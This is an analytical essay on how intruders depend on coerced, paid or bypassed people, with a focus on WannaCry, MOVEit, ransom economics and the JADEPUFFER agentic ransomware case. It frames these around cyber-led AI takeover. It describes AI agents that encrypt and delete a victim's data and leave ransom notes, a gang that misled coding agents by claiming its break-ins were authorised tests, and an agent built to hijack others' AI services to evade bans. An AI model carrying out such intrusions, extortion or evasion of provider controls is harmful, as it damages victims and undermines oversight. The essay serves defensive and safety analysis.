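# After the break-in: coerced, paid and bypassed humans in cybercrime and in cyber-led AI takeover scenarios

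## The stages after an intrusion and the ways humans enter them

A computer intrusion is unauthorised access to somebody else's system. Many intrusions start with a lie, such as an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Others are purely technical: the intruder gets in through a software flaw or a misconfiguration without deceiving or recruiting anyone. An intruder who wants money, computing power or equipment has more to do after getting in, and much of that work depends on other people, such as victims who pay, firms that rent out servers and account holders who pass money along. These people also matter to a debate in AI safety about whether a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could gain decisive power mainly by hacking.

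### From access to something usable

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped a large US federal agency respond to a break-in that began in July 2024. CISA found that the intruders had entered through a flaw in an internet-facing server, eleven days after the flaw was made public. They entered a second server the same way and moved on to two more. The agency missed an early alert and didn't notice the intruders for three weeks. CISA mentions no employee who opened a malicious attachment or took a bribe.

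By then the intruders controlled four machines. CISA reported no ransom demand or stolen money, and did not give the intruders' purpose. Spying would fit, and a spy may need only access. A thief would need much more and would have to hurry, since the agency began cutting the intruders off as soon as it noticed them. An outside party, a commercial cloud firm, was also already involved, because the intruders worked through a server it rents to customers.

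Four later stages can turn access into something the intruder can use.

- **Extorting** is demanding payment under threat, for instance to unlock files or keep stolen data private. Somebody on the victim's side has to decide to pay, even when the demand comes from a program that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did in 2017.
- **Hosting** is getting computers to run on, whether the intruder rents them from a provider or steals the use of them.
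- **Moving money** takes stolen value to where the thief can spend it and the victim cannot recall it, the point known as cash-out. A bank, a currency exchange or a money mule (a person whose account receives stolen money and passes it on) may stand in the way or help.
- **Acquiring hardware** is getting physical equipment, such as the chips that run AI models, into a place where the intruder has the use of it. Ordinarily somebody sells it, somebody ships it and somebody plugs it in.

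Few crimes go through all four stages in order. Hosting often comes before the break-in, as it did at the federal agency. A thief who takes cryptocurrency directly doesn't need to extort anyone, and a ransomware gang can profit without ever buying chips.

The list draws partly on *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a survey by Thomas, Huang and colleagues of the criminal economy behind internet fraud. The survey divides that economy into profit centres, where money passes from victims to criminals; support centres, which sell criminals what they need; and cash-out services. Its worked example is a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. He buys bulk accounts from a supplier, who pays for internet connections that hide the accounts' common origin, for people to solve the puzzles meant to keep robots out, and for phone numbers to pass text-message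 checks. Other people handle the web address, the hosting, the card payments and the manufacture of the bags. The survey doesn't include hardware of the fourth kind because the frauds it covers didn't need it.

Specialists make crime easier to enter, as van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also point out in *Plug and Prey?*. But a criminal who buys every part depends on every seller, and Thomas and colleagues argue that defenders should attack those dependencies instead of only protecting individual computers. They caution that, when they wrote, it was an open question whether most criminals bought parts this way.

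### Persuasion, coercion, payment and bypass

When a stage involves a human decision, the intruder can try to change the decision or avoid the need for it. *Persuasion* influences a person by changing what they believe or want, and deception is its dishonest form. *Coercion* influences a person by threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be. *Payment* influences a person by offering something they value, whether or not they know who they are working for. *Bypass* completes the stage without a human decision, for example by running on a stolen machine.

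Bypass is roughly comparable to physical coercion. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, which uses force on a body, from volitional coercion, which works through the victim's own choice. A man dragged out of a room does not choose to leave. The owner of a hijacked server is in a similar position, although the force is applied to the machine. Bypass attracts intruders because they don't need the owner's cooperation.

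Coercion and payment are harder to keep apart than they look. Most modern work on the difference starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his conditions in slightly simplified form, and with a ransomware gang and a hospital in the two roles they come out like this:

1. The gang aims to keep the hospital from refusing to pay.
2. The gang sends the hospital a message.
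3. According to the message, the gang will answer a refusal with something that makes refusing less attractive than paying.
4. The hospital's managers find this credible.
5. They do not refuse.
6. Part of their reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Nozick requires all six, so on his account a gang whose victim ignores the threat and restores its files from backup has only attempted coercion. Some philosophers disagree and treat coercion as a technique that someone can use without success. Nozick's reading is more useful for working out how attackers got their money, since a threat that the victim defies brings in none.

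Offers can meet the third condition as well as threats, since a travel agent also makes refusing less attractive by promising a holiday to those who pay. The usual way to tell the two apart is to compare what happens if the person refuses with a baseline. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than the baseline of an ordinary walk home, so the robber is making a threat. The travel agent is making an offer, because a person who refuses is no worse off than before.

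Ransomware is a borderline case because whether the gang is coercing its victim or making an offer depends on the baseline. Suppose the gang has already locked a hospital's files and is selling the key. If the hospital refuses, its files simply stay locked. Compared with that baseline, the gang is making an offer, and a generous one if the price is low.

Nozick considered a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. In 1981, David Zimmerman argued instead that an offer is coercive if it compares badly with the recipient's situation without the proposer's interference.

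The ransom demand counts as coercion under either approach. Zimmerman's is easier to apply to intrusions because it doesn't require deciding what the victim wants or deserves. Without the gang, the hospital could read its files. The "otherwise" in the definition of coercion therefore means *had the intruder left this person alone*.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard book on the subject, sets a stricter test with two parts. Refusal must leave the person worse off than they *ought* to be, which often means that the threat would violate their rights, and they must have no reasonable choice but to give in. This test suits a court deciding whether a contract binds or an accused person deserves blame, but it is less suited to tracing an attack. A company with good backups that pays to avoid a week of repairs had a reasonable alternative, so its case probably fails the second part,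 yet it paid because of the threat. The first part is also awkward because it depends on a moral judgement. Kiener reports the objection that a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber's threat does, even if it is legitimate. A government that threatens to prosecute a hosting firm unless it drops a criminal customer is also using a threat, and it would be odd not to call that coercion.

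Wertheimer's test is more helpful on payment. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article about paying volunteers in medical research that deliberately infects them, applies the test and finds no coercion, because an offer of payment adds an option and the volunteer can still decline. The same goes for a courier or a server firm that takes a criminal's money. Joel Feinberg, however, argued that an offer can coerce when the alternative is unbearable, as when a rich man will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Someone who lends out a bank account to pay the rent may feel similarly cornered. But however ugly the arrangement is, the intruder did not cause the poverty, so under the baseline above it counts as payment.

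### When motives mix

Real cases usually combine more than one form. An extortionist who falsely claims to hold stolen data is both lying and threatening, and the threat works only if the target believes it. A paid helper may have been lied to about the job. Philosophers use the word "throffer" for a proposal that combines a reward for agreeing with a penalty for declining. For example, a gang might offer a bank employee a share of the money and threaten to tell the manager about "last time" if the employee refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts throffers as threats because refusal leaves the person below the baseline.

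We can sort most of these cases by asking which motive, if it were gone, would make the person stop. Kiener gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over his money out of pity. He would have done so without the gun but not without the pity, so coercion did not move him, whatever the robber intended.

Knowing whether a helper was deceived helps show what would have prevented the act. A warning from the bank may be enough to stop a helper who would quit if he learned the truth. If he already knows the truth and stays for the money, only a better wage elsewhere or a fear of prison is likely to stop him.

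The question can also have two answers, or none. A recruit who would leave if the pay stopped, and would also leave if he learned what the money was for, is moved by both payment and deception, and the description should include both. A harder case is a helper who is both threatened and well paid, when either motive alone would have kept him helping. Removing one would change nothing, so the question seems to imply that neither moved him. Nozick's sixth condition handles this case better because it requires only that the threat be *part* of the reason. For such a person, it is sensible to record both motives and admit that nobody can say which one moved him.

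### How far a stage depends on people

A stage has a human dependency if it fails, or becomes much harder or more expensive, when the people involved refuse. The degree of dependency varies. A human is *needed* where the intruder has no known substitute, *used* where a substitute exists but is harder or more expensive, and *absent* where the stage involves no human decision. Extortion needs a victim who decides to pay, and no software can replace that decision. An intruder who rents a server when he could have taken over a stranger's machine is using the rental firm without needing it. If he takes over the machine instead, the human is absent from that stage.

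The grade applies to the role, not to the particular person in it, since a gang may need someone to collect cash without caring who. A stage is a chokepoint if so few people or firms fill a role in it that their refusal would stop many attackers. Criminals' use of a person is weak evidence that they needed one. The puzzle-solvers in the handbag example show that human labour was worth paying for at the time, but software may since have become cheaper, so a grade of "no known substitute" holds only as of a particular date.

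People also differ in when they decide. Some decide on the spot, such as a manager who approves a ransom or a clerk who releases a transfer. Others run an automated service that accepts customers without reviewing each one, and they decide only later, when somebody complains. An intruder can do a lot with such a service without persuading anybody, but its operators can still withdraw it.

The German email provider Posteo used that power on 27 June 2017, during the outbreak of the malware known as Petya or NotPetya. Fortune (2017) reported that the ransom note told victims to pay in bitcoin and then email proof of payment to a Posteo address. Posteo's staff learned of this around midday and blocked the mailbox immediately, according to a company statement that TechSpot quoted. By TechSpot's last count, victims had made 29 payments totaling $7,497, and they now had no way to reach the people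 they had paid. Europol, the EU's police agency, advised victims not to pay, citing the blocked mailbox.

The episode is less impressive as a defeat for extortion than it sounds. In a later update, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *Email green, secure, simple and ad-free*, Posteo cited analyses by two security companies which found that the malware destroyed data instead of locking it. Paying would have recovered nothing even if the mailbox had stayed open, and the attackers never replaced the address. The case shows that a provider can cut off a service within hours, but not that doing so stops an extortionist who wants the money, since they would presumably have a second mailbox ready.

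AI companies now hold the same sort of power over attackers who use their commercial models, because their staff can close an attacker's account. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports the security firm Sophos's finding that the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware told AI coding agents its break-ins were authorised security tests. Misleading a model is not persuasion in the sense above, because no person changed their mind.

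Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a malicious agent designed to run on strangers' AI services, so that its operators avoid both the fees and the risk of a ban. Symantec captured the agent's instructions in a decoy system that did not carry them out, so it has documented the design but has not shown that it works. The design would bypass the AI provider's usual control, which is to ban the attacker's account, because the account at risk belongs to someone else.

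### The question for a cyber-led takeover

In the Aur0ra attacks, people still gained entry, launched the ransomware and stood to collect the money. A cyber-led takeover, a scenario in which a misaligned AI gains decisive power mainly through computer intrusion, starts without such people. The AI may be able to break into almost anything and still have no bank account in its own name and no physical means of installing a chip. At which of the four stages would it need a person? At those stages, could it threaten, pay or deceive someone into helping, and would that person have to know what they were working for? At the other stages, would bypassing people work at the scale a takeover requires, or only at the scale of a crime? Would the people who could refuse to help, or withdraw a service they already provided, find out in time to do so?

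## Ransom demands after mass exploitation: WannaCry and MOVEit

In two large extortion campaigns, the intruders got in through software flaws without tricking anyone, so the victims' decision to pay can be studied almost in isolation. WannaCry, a self-spreading program, locked files on computers around the world in May 2017. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p stole data from organisations that used the file-transfer software MOVEit. WannaCry's operators collected about $143,000. Cl0p may have made more than 500 times as much from fewer than 3,000 organisations.

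### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry spread between Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. According to the security vendor Adaptive Security, researchers at Kaspersky never found an email that carried it. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the outbreak, so the program reached machines whose owners hadn't installed the update. The SSL Store's *WannaCry Ransom Total* puts the number of infected devices at nearly a quarter of a million, a vendor's figure best treated as an order of magnitude. CoinDesk (2017) reported victims in more than 150 countries, and Fortune named British National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and Honda's car factories among them.

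An infected computer displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) found only a little over $33,000 in the operators' accounts on 14 May, two days into the outbreak, and SecurityWeek later reported more than 260 payments. When the operators began to move the coins in early August, they were worth a little over $140,000. At the minimum of $300 each, that is fewer than 500 payments, or roughly one for every 500 infected machines. The true number was probably smaller, because bitcoin had gained value over the summer.

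Other ransomware collected far more. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018), in *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, traced at least $12.8 million in payments to 35 ransomware families between 2013 and mid-2017. WannaCry's takings equal about 1% of that. CryptoWall, an older family, received 3,730 ransom payments worth $2.2 million, according to *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018).

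A programming mistake helps explain the poor return. Ransomware normally gives each victim a separate payment address, so that the operator can see who has paid and send the right key. WannaCry's developers seem to have intended the same, but Symantec found that a timing bug kept the program from using individual addresses, so all the victims sent their money to the same three. McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* notes that the program gave each machine its own identifying number, which should have made individual decryption possible. But the operators apparently could not match payments to these numbers, so they did not know whose files to unlock.

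Quartz spoke to one victim, Gren, three days into the outbreak, 26 minutes before his ransom was due to double. He had lost his family photos, work files and music, and was willing to pay $300 to get them back, but he hesitated because he didn't believe the operators would unlock anything. Some people had told him that friends of theirs had recovered files, but he couldn't confirm it. Check Point knew of no recovery at the time and told victims not to pay. Adaptive Security claims that paying never worked, which is hard to be sure of given the stories Gren had heard. Whether it ever worked made little difference to his choice, since he could act only on what he had reason to expect.

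Adaptive Security cites an estimate that WannaCry cost NHS England alone £92 million, hundreds of times what the operators collected worldwide. An intruder can do enormous damage and still make little money if the people who could pay don't believe that paying will help.

### MOVEit, 2023

Cl0p targeted organisations and stole their data without locking anything. CISA (2023) and the FBI reported that it got in through a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a Progress Software product that governments, banks and other bodies use to send and receive files. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* dates the thefts to 27 May at the latest, four days before Progress published a fix. No employee of a victim had to open or approve anything, and prompt updating would not have helped in those four days.

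People may still have played a part before the break-in, by selling Cl0p the flaw it used. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, has followed five Cl0p campaigns of this type. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), it says the method begins with buying an unknown flaw in widely used software. The flaw for the first campaign, against users of Accellion's file-transfer product in 2021, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. On that account, Cl0p deceived nobody, and a single payment let it attack every organisation that ran the software.

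By June 2024, Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organisations and about 95.8 million affected people, using breach notifications, company filings and Cl0p's website. Coveware estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 organisations were affected and that about 2.5% of them paid, which would be 50 to 75 organisations.

The estimate of income is weaker. In July 2023, with the extortion still under way, Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) forecast that Cl0p might earn $75–100 million, nearly all from a few victims who gave in to very high demands. Coveware's later review of the campaigns gives no final total. Spread over 50 to 75 payers, the forecast implies $1–2 million each. Coveware also wrote in 2023 that victims who paid had given several times the then-average ransom of $740,144, which would point to fewer payers or a larger total. The estimates of payers and income are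 only roughly consistent, so "probably tens of millions of dollars" is safer than either end of the range.

The 2.5% payment rate depends heavily on which victims are counted as having been asked to pay. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 84% of known victim organisations were hit through a vendor. A school whose pension provider's contractor used MOVEit counts as a victim, but it may never have considered paying, particularly if it thought the contractor would deal with Cl0p. If all the payers were among the 16% that Cl0p hit directly, between 12% and 17% of that group would have paid, which is an upper bound.

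Coveware's estimates for the whole series are below. The numbers of payers are simple multiplication.

| Cl0p campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share paying | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | – |
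| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | among the lowest seen | – |

The share of victims who paid fell with each campaign, at least as far as Cleo, and Coveware presents this as mass theft becoming steadily less profitable. But MOVEit produced more payers than either earlier campaign and, if the forecast was about right, more money than the tens of millions Coveware credits to Accellion. More victims and larger demands made up for the lower payment rate. Income seems to have collapsed only with Cleo, and even there "none recorded" means none that Coveware knew of.

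### When a victim pays

A simple rule makes it easier to see why two intrusions on this scale had such different results. Suppose a victim that refuses will suffer a loss V. If it pays, it spends the ransom R and the legal and other costs of paying, C, and it still suffers V if the extortionist doesn't deliver. Write q for the chance, as the victim sees it, that the extortionist does deliver. The expected cost of refusing is V, and the expected cost of paying is R + C + (1 − q) × V. Paying is therefore the cheaper course when

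**q × V > R + C.**

Suppose a manufacturer will lose $2 million if its files stay locked. The ransom is $500,000, and lawyers and negotiators will cost another $100,000, so paying would cost $600,000 in total. If the managers think there is an 80% chance of getting a working key, q × V is $1.6 million and they pay. If they put the chance at 20%, q × V is $400,000 and they refuse. The break-even point is 30%. The intruder has the same control over the files in both cases, so whether he gets paid depends on how likely the managers think he is to supply a working key.

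This kind of coercion therefore depends partly on persuasion. Nozick's fourth condition was that the victim finds the threat credible. A ransom demand also needs a credible promise that payment will end the harm. WannaCry's threat was credible because the files were already locked, but victims had little reason to believe that paying would unlock them. For someone in Gren's position who put q at 5%, paying $300 made sense only if the files were worth more than $6,000 to them.

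Stolen data complicates the rule, because the harm hasn't yet happened when the demand arrives. Let *a* be the chance that the gang publishes the data if the victim refuses, *b* the chance that it gets out even if the victim pays, and L the harm that publication would do. Paying only lowers the chance of publication from *a* to *b*, so the victim should pay when (*a* − *b*) × L exceeds R + C. If the gang seems likely to leak the data either way, the victim gains little by paying, however frightening the gang is. L should also leave out costs that paying wouldn't prevent. A company that has lost customers' records generally has to notify regulators and may face lawsuits whether it pays or not.

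In practice, managers don't calculate this. Coveware observes in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* that first-time victims are strongly inclined to avoid losses and slow to accept that a payment may go badly. But the rule separates the factors that can change the decision. Good backups lower V, a record of broken promises lowers q, a discount lowers R, and a legal ban raises C.

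Coveware's 2023 article models an extortionist's expected income as the chance of payment times the amount, added up over all his victims, and sets it against his costs. A small dental practice without backups is likely to pay but can't pay much, while a large listed company can pay a great deal but probably won't. In most attacks he has to spend days or weeks inside each victim's network, so each refusal wastes a lot of work. In mass exploitation, the main cost is finding or buying the flaw, which is the same for ten victims as for two thousand, so he can accept refusals from almost all of them.

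The intruder still needs some victims to pay, but no single payment matters much to him, and no small group of victims could cut off his income by refusing. Nearly all of several thousand organisations would have to refuse without coordinating. Something close to this may have happened after the Cleo attacks.

### Why promises to delete data lost credit

A victim can check whether a gang has unlocked their files, but nobody can verify that it has deleted stolen data, since a copy may survive anywhere. For years, advisers responded to this problem by arguing that a gang has a financial reason to keep its word, because its reputation affects whether future victims pay.

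That argument was tested in February 2024, when police from several countries took over the systems of LockBit, one of the biggest ransomware gangs, and found data that it had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware admits that the advice to pay had looked reasonable given the outcomes visible at the time. LockBit could keep every file without hurting its reputation, as long as victims didn't see their data leak. Cl0p had given a smaller warning during the MOVEit campaign. It announced that it had deleted data taken from governments, cities and police, but in July 2023, Emsisoft records, it listed the British and Irish communications regulators on its leak site.

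In the Klue case of June 2026, a fairly new group called Icarus broke into Klue, a software supplier, and took millions of sales records belonging to its customers. Somebody then reportedly paid to have the data deleted, though Coveware says only that the payment was "purportedly" made, and the details may change. A separate criminal group was later found to have the victims' names and samples of the data, so the customers remained open to further demands. Even a gang that means to delete its own copy can't guarantee that others will delete theirs, so *b*, as defined above, stays high whatever the first gang does.

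The share of victims who paid may also have fallen for other reasons. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, so they depended less on its word, and the data stolen from Cleo's users was mostly not very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the Oracle campaign of 2025. Coveware reports that the victims generally couldn't tell what Cl0p had taken and that the data was often commercially sensitive. In 2021, those conditions would have suggested that many victims would pay, but the Oracle victims engaged less than those in almost any earlier Cl0p campaign. This is fairly good evidence that expectations about paying had changed, and not just the value of the data. However, Coveware advises victims against these payments, and its clients may not be typical because they are the most likely to have heard its arguments.

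### How many victims pay now

Published payment rates range from 15% to 48%, mostly because the sources count different groups of victims. Besides Coveware, the main sources are *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, and *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos' survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year.

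| Source | Who is in the sample | Period | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | its clients, all types of extortion | last quarter of 2025 | about 20% |
| Coveware | its clients, data theft only | second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Chainalysis | ransomware victims worldwide, estimated | 2025 | 28% |
| Sophos | organisations with 100–5,000 staff whose data attackers encrypted | year to early 2026 | 48% |

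Coveware's overall payment rate fell to another record low in the second quarter of 2026, so it was presumably below the 20% of late 2025. The theft-only rate varies more. It was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), and rose to about 25% in the fourth before the drop to 15%.

Sophos's 48% looks like an outlier partly because it leaves out every organisation that stopped the attack before losing access to its data. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of surveyed cases. If 48% of those victims paid, payers made up about 27% of all the organisations hit, which is close to Chainalysis's estimate. The remaining gap with Coveware's figure is also plausible, because Coveware's clients have hired professionals who tell them not to pay gangs to delete stolen data, while Sophos's sample includes victims who dealt with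 the gang on their own.

However, the match between 27% and 28% shouldn't inspire much confidence. Chainalysis says that the rate "potentially" reached a record low, and it links the fall to a 50% rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites. Gangs exaggerate these claims, and Arete, an incident response firm, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier rates as 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. If the rate is payments divided by claimed victims, a 50% rise in claims would lower it from 63.8% to about 43% even if the number of payments stayed the same. The older figures are also hard to reconcile with Coveware's, which was 34% for the second quarter of 2023. Both series show a decline, but their levels aren't comparable.

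The reported amounts differ for similar reasons. Chainalysis put the median payment at $59,556 in 2025, Coveware put it at $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and Sophos's survey put it at $769,000. Blockchain records include payments from very small victims, whereas Sophos asked only organisations with at least 100 staff. Chainalysis puts total payments for 2025 at $820 million, down 8% from 2024, and expects to revise that to $900 million or more as it identifies further transactions. So far, the drop in the share of victims who pay has only slightly reduced the industry's income. How much computing power such sums could rent matters for takeover scenarios, and is discussed later with their other assumptions.

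Theft-only extortion still produces very large payments. The average payment Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026 was $1.88 million, up 176% in three months, mainly because the group Silent Ransom had stolen confidential files from prominent law firms. The group got in by phoning staff while posing as IT support and, in some cases, by walking into the offices. Law firms depend on keeping secrets, so even a modest reduction in the chance of a leak may be worth millions to them.

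Gangs have responded to victims' refusals to pay by involving more people in the crime. Arete describes groups that contact a victim's employees and customers during negotiations, and Coveware warns of hoax emergency calls that send armed police to executives' homes. Both tactics add new harms to the threat, which is easier for a gang than repairing its reputation. Coveware also reports that a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom for access through his work computer. It attributes this to shrinking profits, which push gangs towards large organisations with better-defended software. If Coveware is right, victims' refusals to pay have made insiders more valuable to gangs trying to break in. Some gangs are also handing work to software, including negotiation. In the next case, an AI agent ran an attack and left a ransom demand.

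### Payment bans and sanctions

Governments can raise C, the cost of paying, and sanctions already do so unevenly. The US Treasury warned in a 2021 advisory that it can penalise a victim for sending money to a sanctioned group even if the victim didn't know who the group was. Because gangs change names and share members, a company can rarely be certain whom it is paying, so its lawyers have to count some risk of a penalty as part of the cost. The 2025 sanctions that Chainalysis describes instead targeted firms that rented servers to gangs, which makes attacks more expensive but doesn't change the victim's choice.

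The UK has proposed going further. In July 2025, after a public consultation, the Home Office said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, including the NHS, local councils and schools. Other businesses would have to tell the government before paying, and officials could warn them if the payment risked breaking sanctions law. The ban needs legislation, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, did not include it.

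Sophos's survey gives some support to starting a ban on ransom payments with the public sector. Of the local and state governments whose data was encrypted, 72% paid, the highest rate of any sector and more than twice that in retail. That figure is probably based on fewer than a hundred governments, since 1,214 respondents were divided among about fifteen sectors. Still, it suggests that a ban would change behaviour that is now common.

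The main argument for banning ransom payments is that gangs will avoid victims they believe can't legally pay, such as a council covered by the ban. This argument is strongest for gangs that pick their victims. It is much weaker for WannaCry, which spread to hospitals without anyone choosing them, and for MOVEit, whose victims had in common only that they or one of their suppliers used the same software. A ban would have reduced the attackers' income from these victims but would not have prevented the attacks.

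Critics object that a ban would lead victims to pay in secret, and the payment rule shows why this is a serious worry. Suppose a hospital stands to lose $20 million, faces a ransom of $1 million, and believes there is an 80% chance that paying will get it a working key. Refusing would be cheaper only if the penalty and other costs of paying exceeded $15 million. The victims with the most to lose would therefore be the most likely to defy a ban, and they would have a strong reason to hide the payment. Police would then lose the payment details that help them trace the money, and the gang could threaten to expose the payment as well as the data.

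A council would find it harder to hide a ransom payment than a small private firm would. The payment would have to get past the council's finance staff and auditors, and probably a negotiator and a currency broker who would be risking prosecution, while the firm's owner might not need to tell anyone. Banning payments by public bodies while asking private businesses to give notice roughly follows that difference, although some infrastructure operators are private companies that could pay through a foreign subsidiary. A ban would also make its own success harder to judge, because Coveware's figures depend on victims who ask for help. Those who planned to pay illegally would stop asking, so the recorded payment rate would fall even if the true rate did not. Blockchain tracing would catch only the hidden payments sent to addresses that investigators had already linked to a gang.

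## Ransomware run by an AI agent: JADEPUFFER, 2026

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig described what it called the first documented case of agentic ransomware, an extortion attempt in which an AI agent did the technical work. Such an agent is a program that lets a language model issue commands, read the results and choose what to do next. This one broke into two servers, encrypted records on the second and left a ransom note. A victim who paid would probably not have recovered the records, and the money might have gone to someone unconnected to the attack.

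Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, meaning whoever was behind the agent, but news coverage often uses it for the agent itself.

### Two servers and a ransom note

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. The flaw let outsiders run code on a Langflow server without logging in, so the agent did not have to trick anyone. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* points out that Langflow had fixed the flaw in April 2025, more than a year earlier, but nobody had updated this server.

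The agent searched the first server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to commercial AI and cloud services. It copied Langflow's own database, explored the internal network and set the server to contact the attacker's machine every half hour. Clark does not say whose server it was, but he mentions text "planted" on it and a file saved inside a "jail", so it may have been a decoy for watching attackers.

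The intended target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and a service that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password and used long-known weaknesses to take over the settings service. It then encrypted all 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and added a table containing a ransom note, a Bitcoin address and an email address. It also deleted whole databases. The agent claimed in a code comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of that.

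Sysdig reconstructed the second break-in from material it captured on the first machine, so it knows more about the agent's commands than about what happened to the victim, which it has not named. The Decoder found no confirmation from the victim, the police or another security firm, and noted that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Sysdig therefore gains from announcing a "first". An earlier piece of supposed AI ransomware turned out to be a university prototype, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. Sysdig's evidence is better than that history might suggest, because it published much of the code and the timings.

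### Evidence that a language model was in charge

The most persuasive evidence is how the agent corrected a mistake. It had created an administrator account on the settings service, but its first login failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent a fix that deleted the broken account and rebuilt it by a different method, and the next login worked. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the 15 lines of code. An ordinary script can also retry quickly, but only in ways its author planned for, while this agent made several repairs that fitted the error it had just met.

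The code was also full of comments explaining each step and which databases were most worth deleting. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, while language models do it by default. The agent acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text, which an ordinary scanning program could not do. Clark saw this in sessions weeks apart.

All this is strong evidence that a model wrote and corrected the commands, but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes a ransomware attack on British schools in which retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart, however much the attacker had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. That pattern would be expected if a person picked each task and a model handled the retries, though Baciu could not examine the attacker's machine to check. JADEPUFFER's 31-second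 login repair would fit the same arrangement. The pauses between its tasks would help show whether a person was choosing them, but Sysdig's first report gives exact times only for the login repair. The report does count more than 600 distinct pieces of code in what it calls a compressed period, which would have left a supervisor little time to approve each one.

### The lost key and the Bitcoin address

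The agent's code generated a random encryption key, printed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. However, the agent could evidently read the output of its commands, so if the operator kept a log of the session, it might still contain the key. Nothing suggests that the operator kept one, and a key would not have brought back the databases that the agent had deleted outright. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, from another security vendor's tracker, classes the program as effectively a wiper, which is malware that destroys data.

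The victim could not have known this from the note. It claimed that the agent had encrypted customer data and personal information, but the encryption code Sysdig published covers only the configuration records. The published text of the note doesn't state a ransom amount, so a victim willing to pay would have had to ask for it by email.

The Bitcoin address is a standard example that appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, and so presumably throughout the text used to train language models. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Its balance is zero because someone moves every deposit out immediately.

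Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to an unrelated person who collects whatever others send there by mistake. Or the operator may have given the agent a wallet they controlled, which happens to be the documentation example. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it cannot tell which explanation is right.

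The first reading seems more likely, since the second requires the operator to control one of the most widely copied addresses in Bitcoin. The wallet's activity doesn't help decide between them, because payments from victims would look much the same in these totals as payments from people who had copied an example by accident. Sysdig counts the address among its four lines of evidence for a language model, but the address supports that conclusion only if the first reading is right.

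If it is, the operation could not have collected a ransom through its own note, because any payment would have gone to someone uninvolved.

### What a person still did

Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, chosen the victim and provided the servers. These included the one that controlled the attack and one meant for stolen data. Clark was correcting some early coverage that had described the attack as having no human involvement.

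The origin of the database password is less certain. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports, apparently from the same interview, that a human found the credentials. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports that Clark also said someone had obtained them in an earlier compromise and handed them to the operation. But Sysdig's own report says only that Sysdig did not see the agent take them from the victim's systems and that their origin is unknown. In CyberScoop, the claim that a person got them earlier is inferred from that gap and is not part of Clark's quoted words. A person may well have supplied the password, but the agent could also have found it during a session that Sysdig did not observe.

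Clark also told the interviewer that a human chose the victim, although Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. Juraj Janosik of the security firm ESET was more cautious. He told the Hindustan Times that there is no evidence that the agent chose the target or started the operation, so a human most likely did. The published evidence goes little further, but it is enough to rule out treating JADEPUFFER as an example of an AI that decided to commit extortion.

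### The second attack

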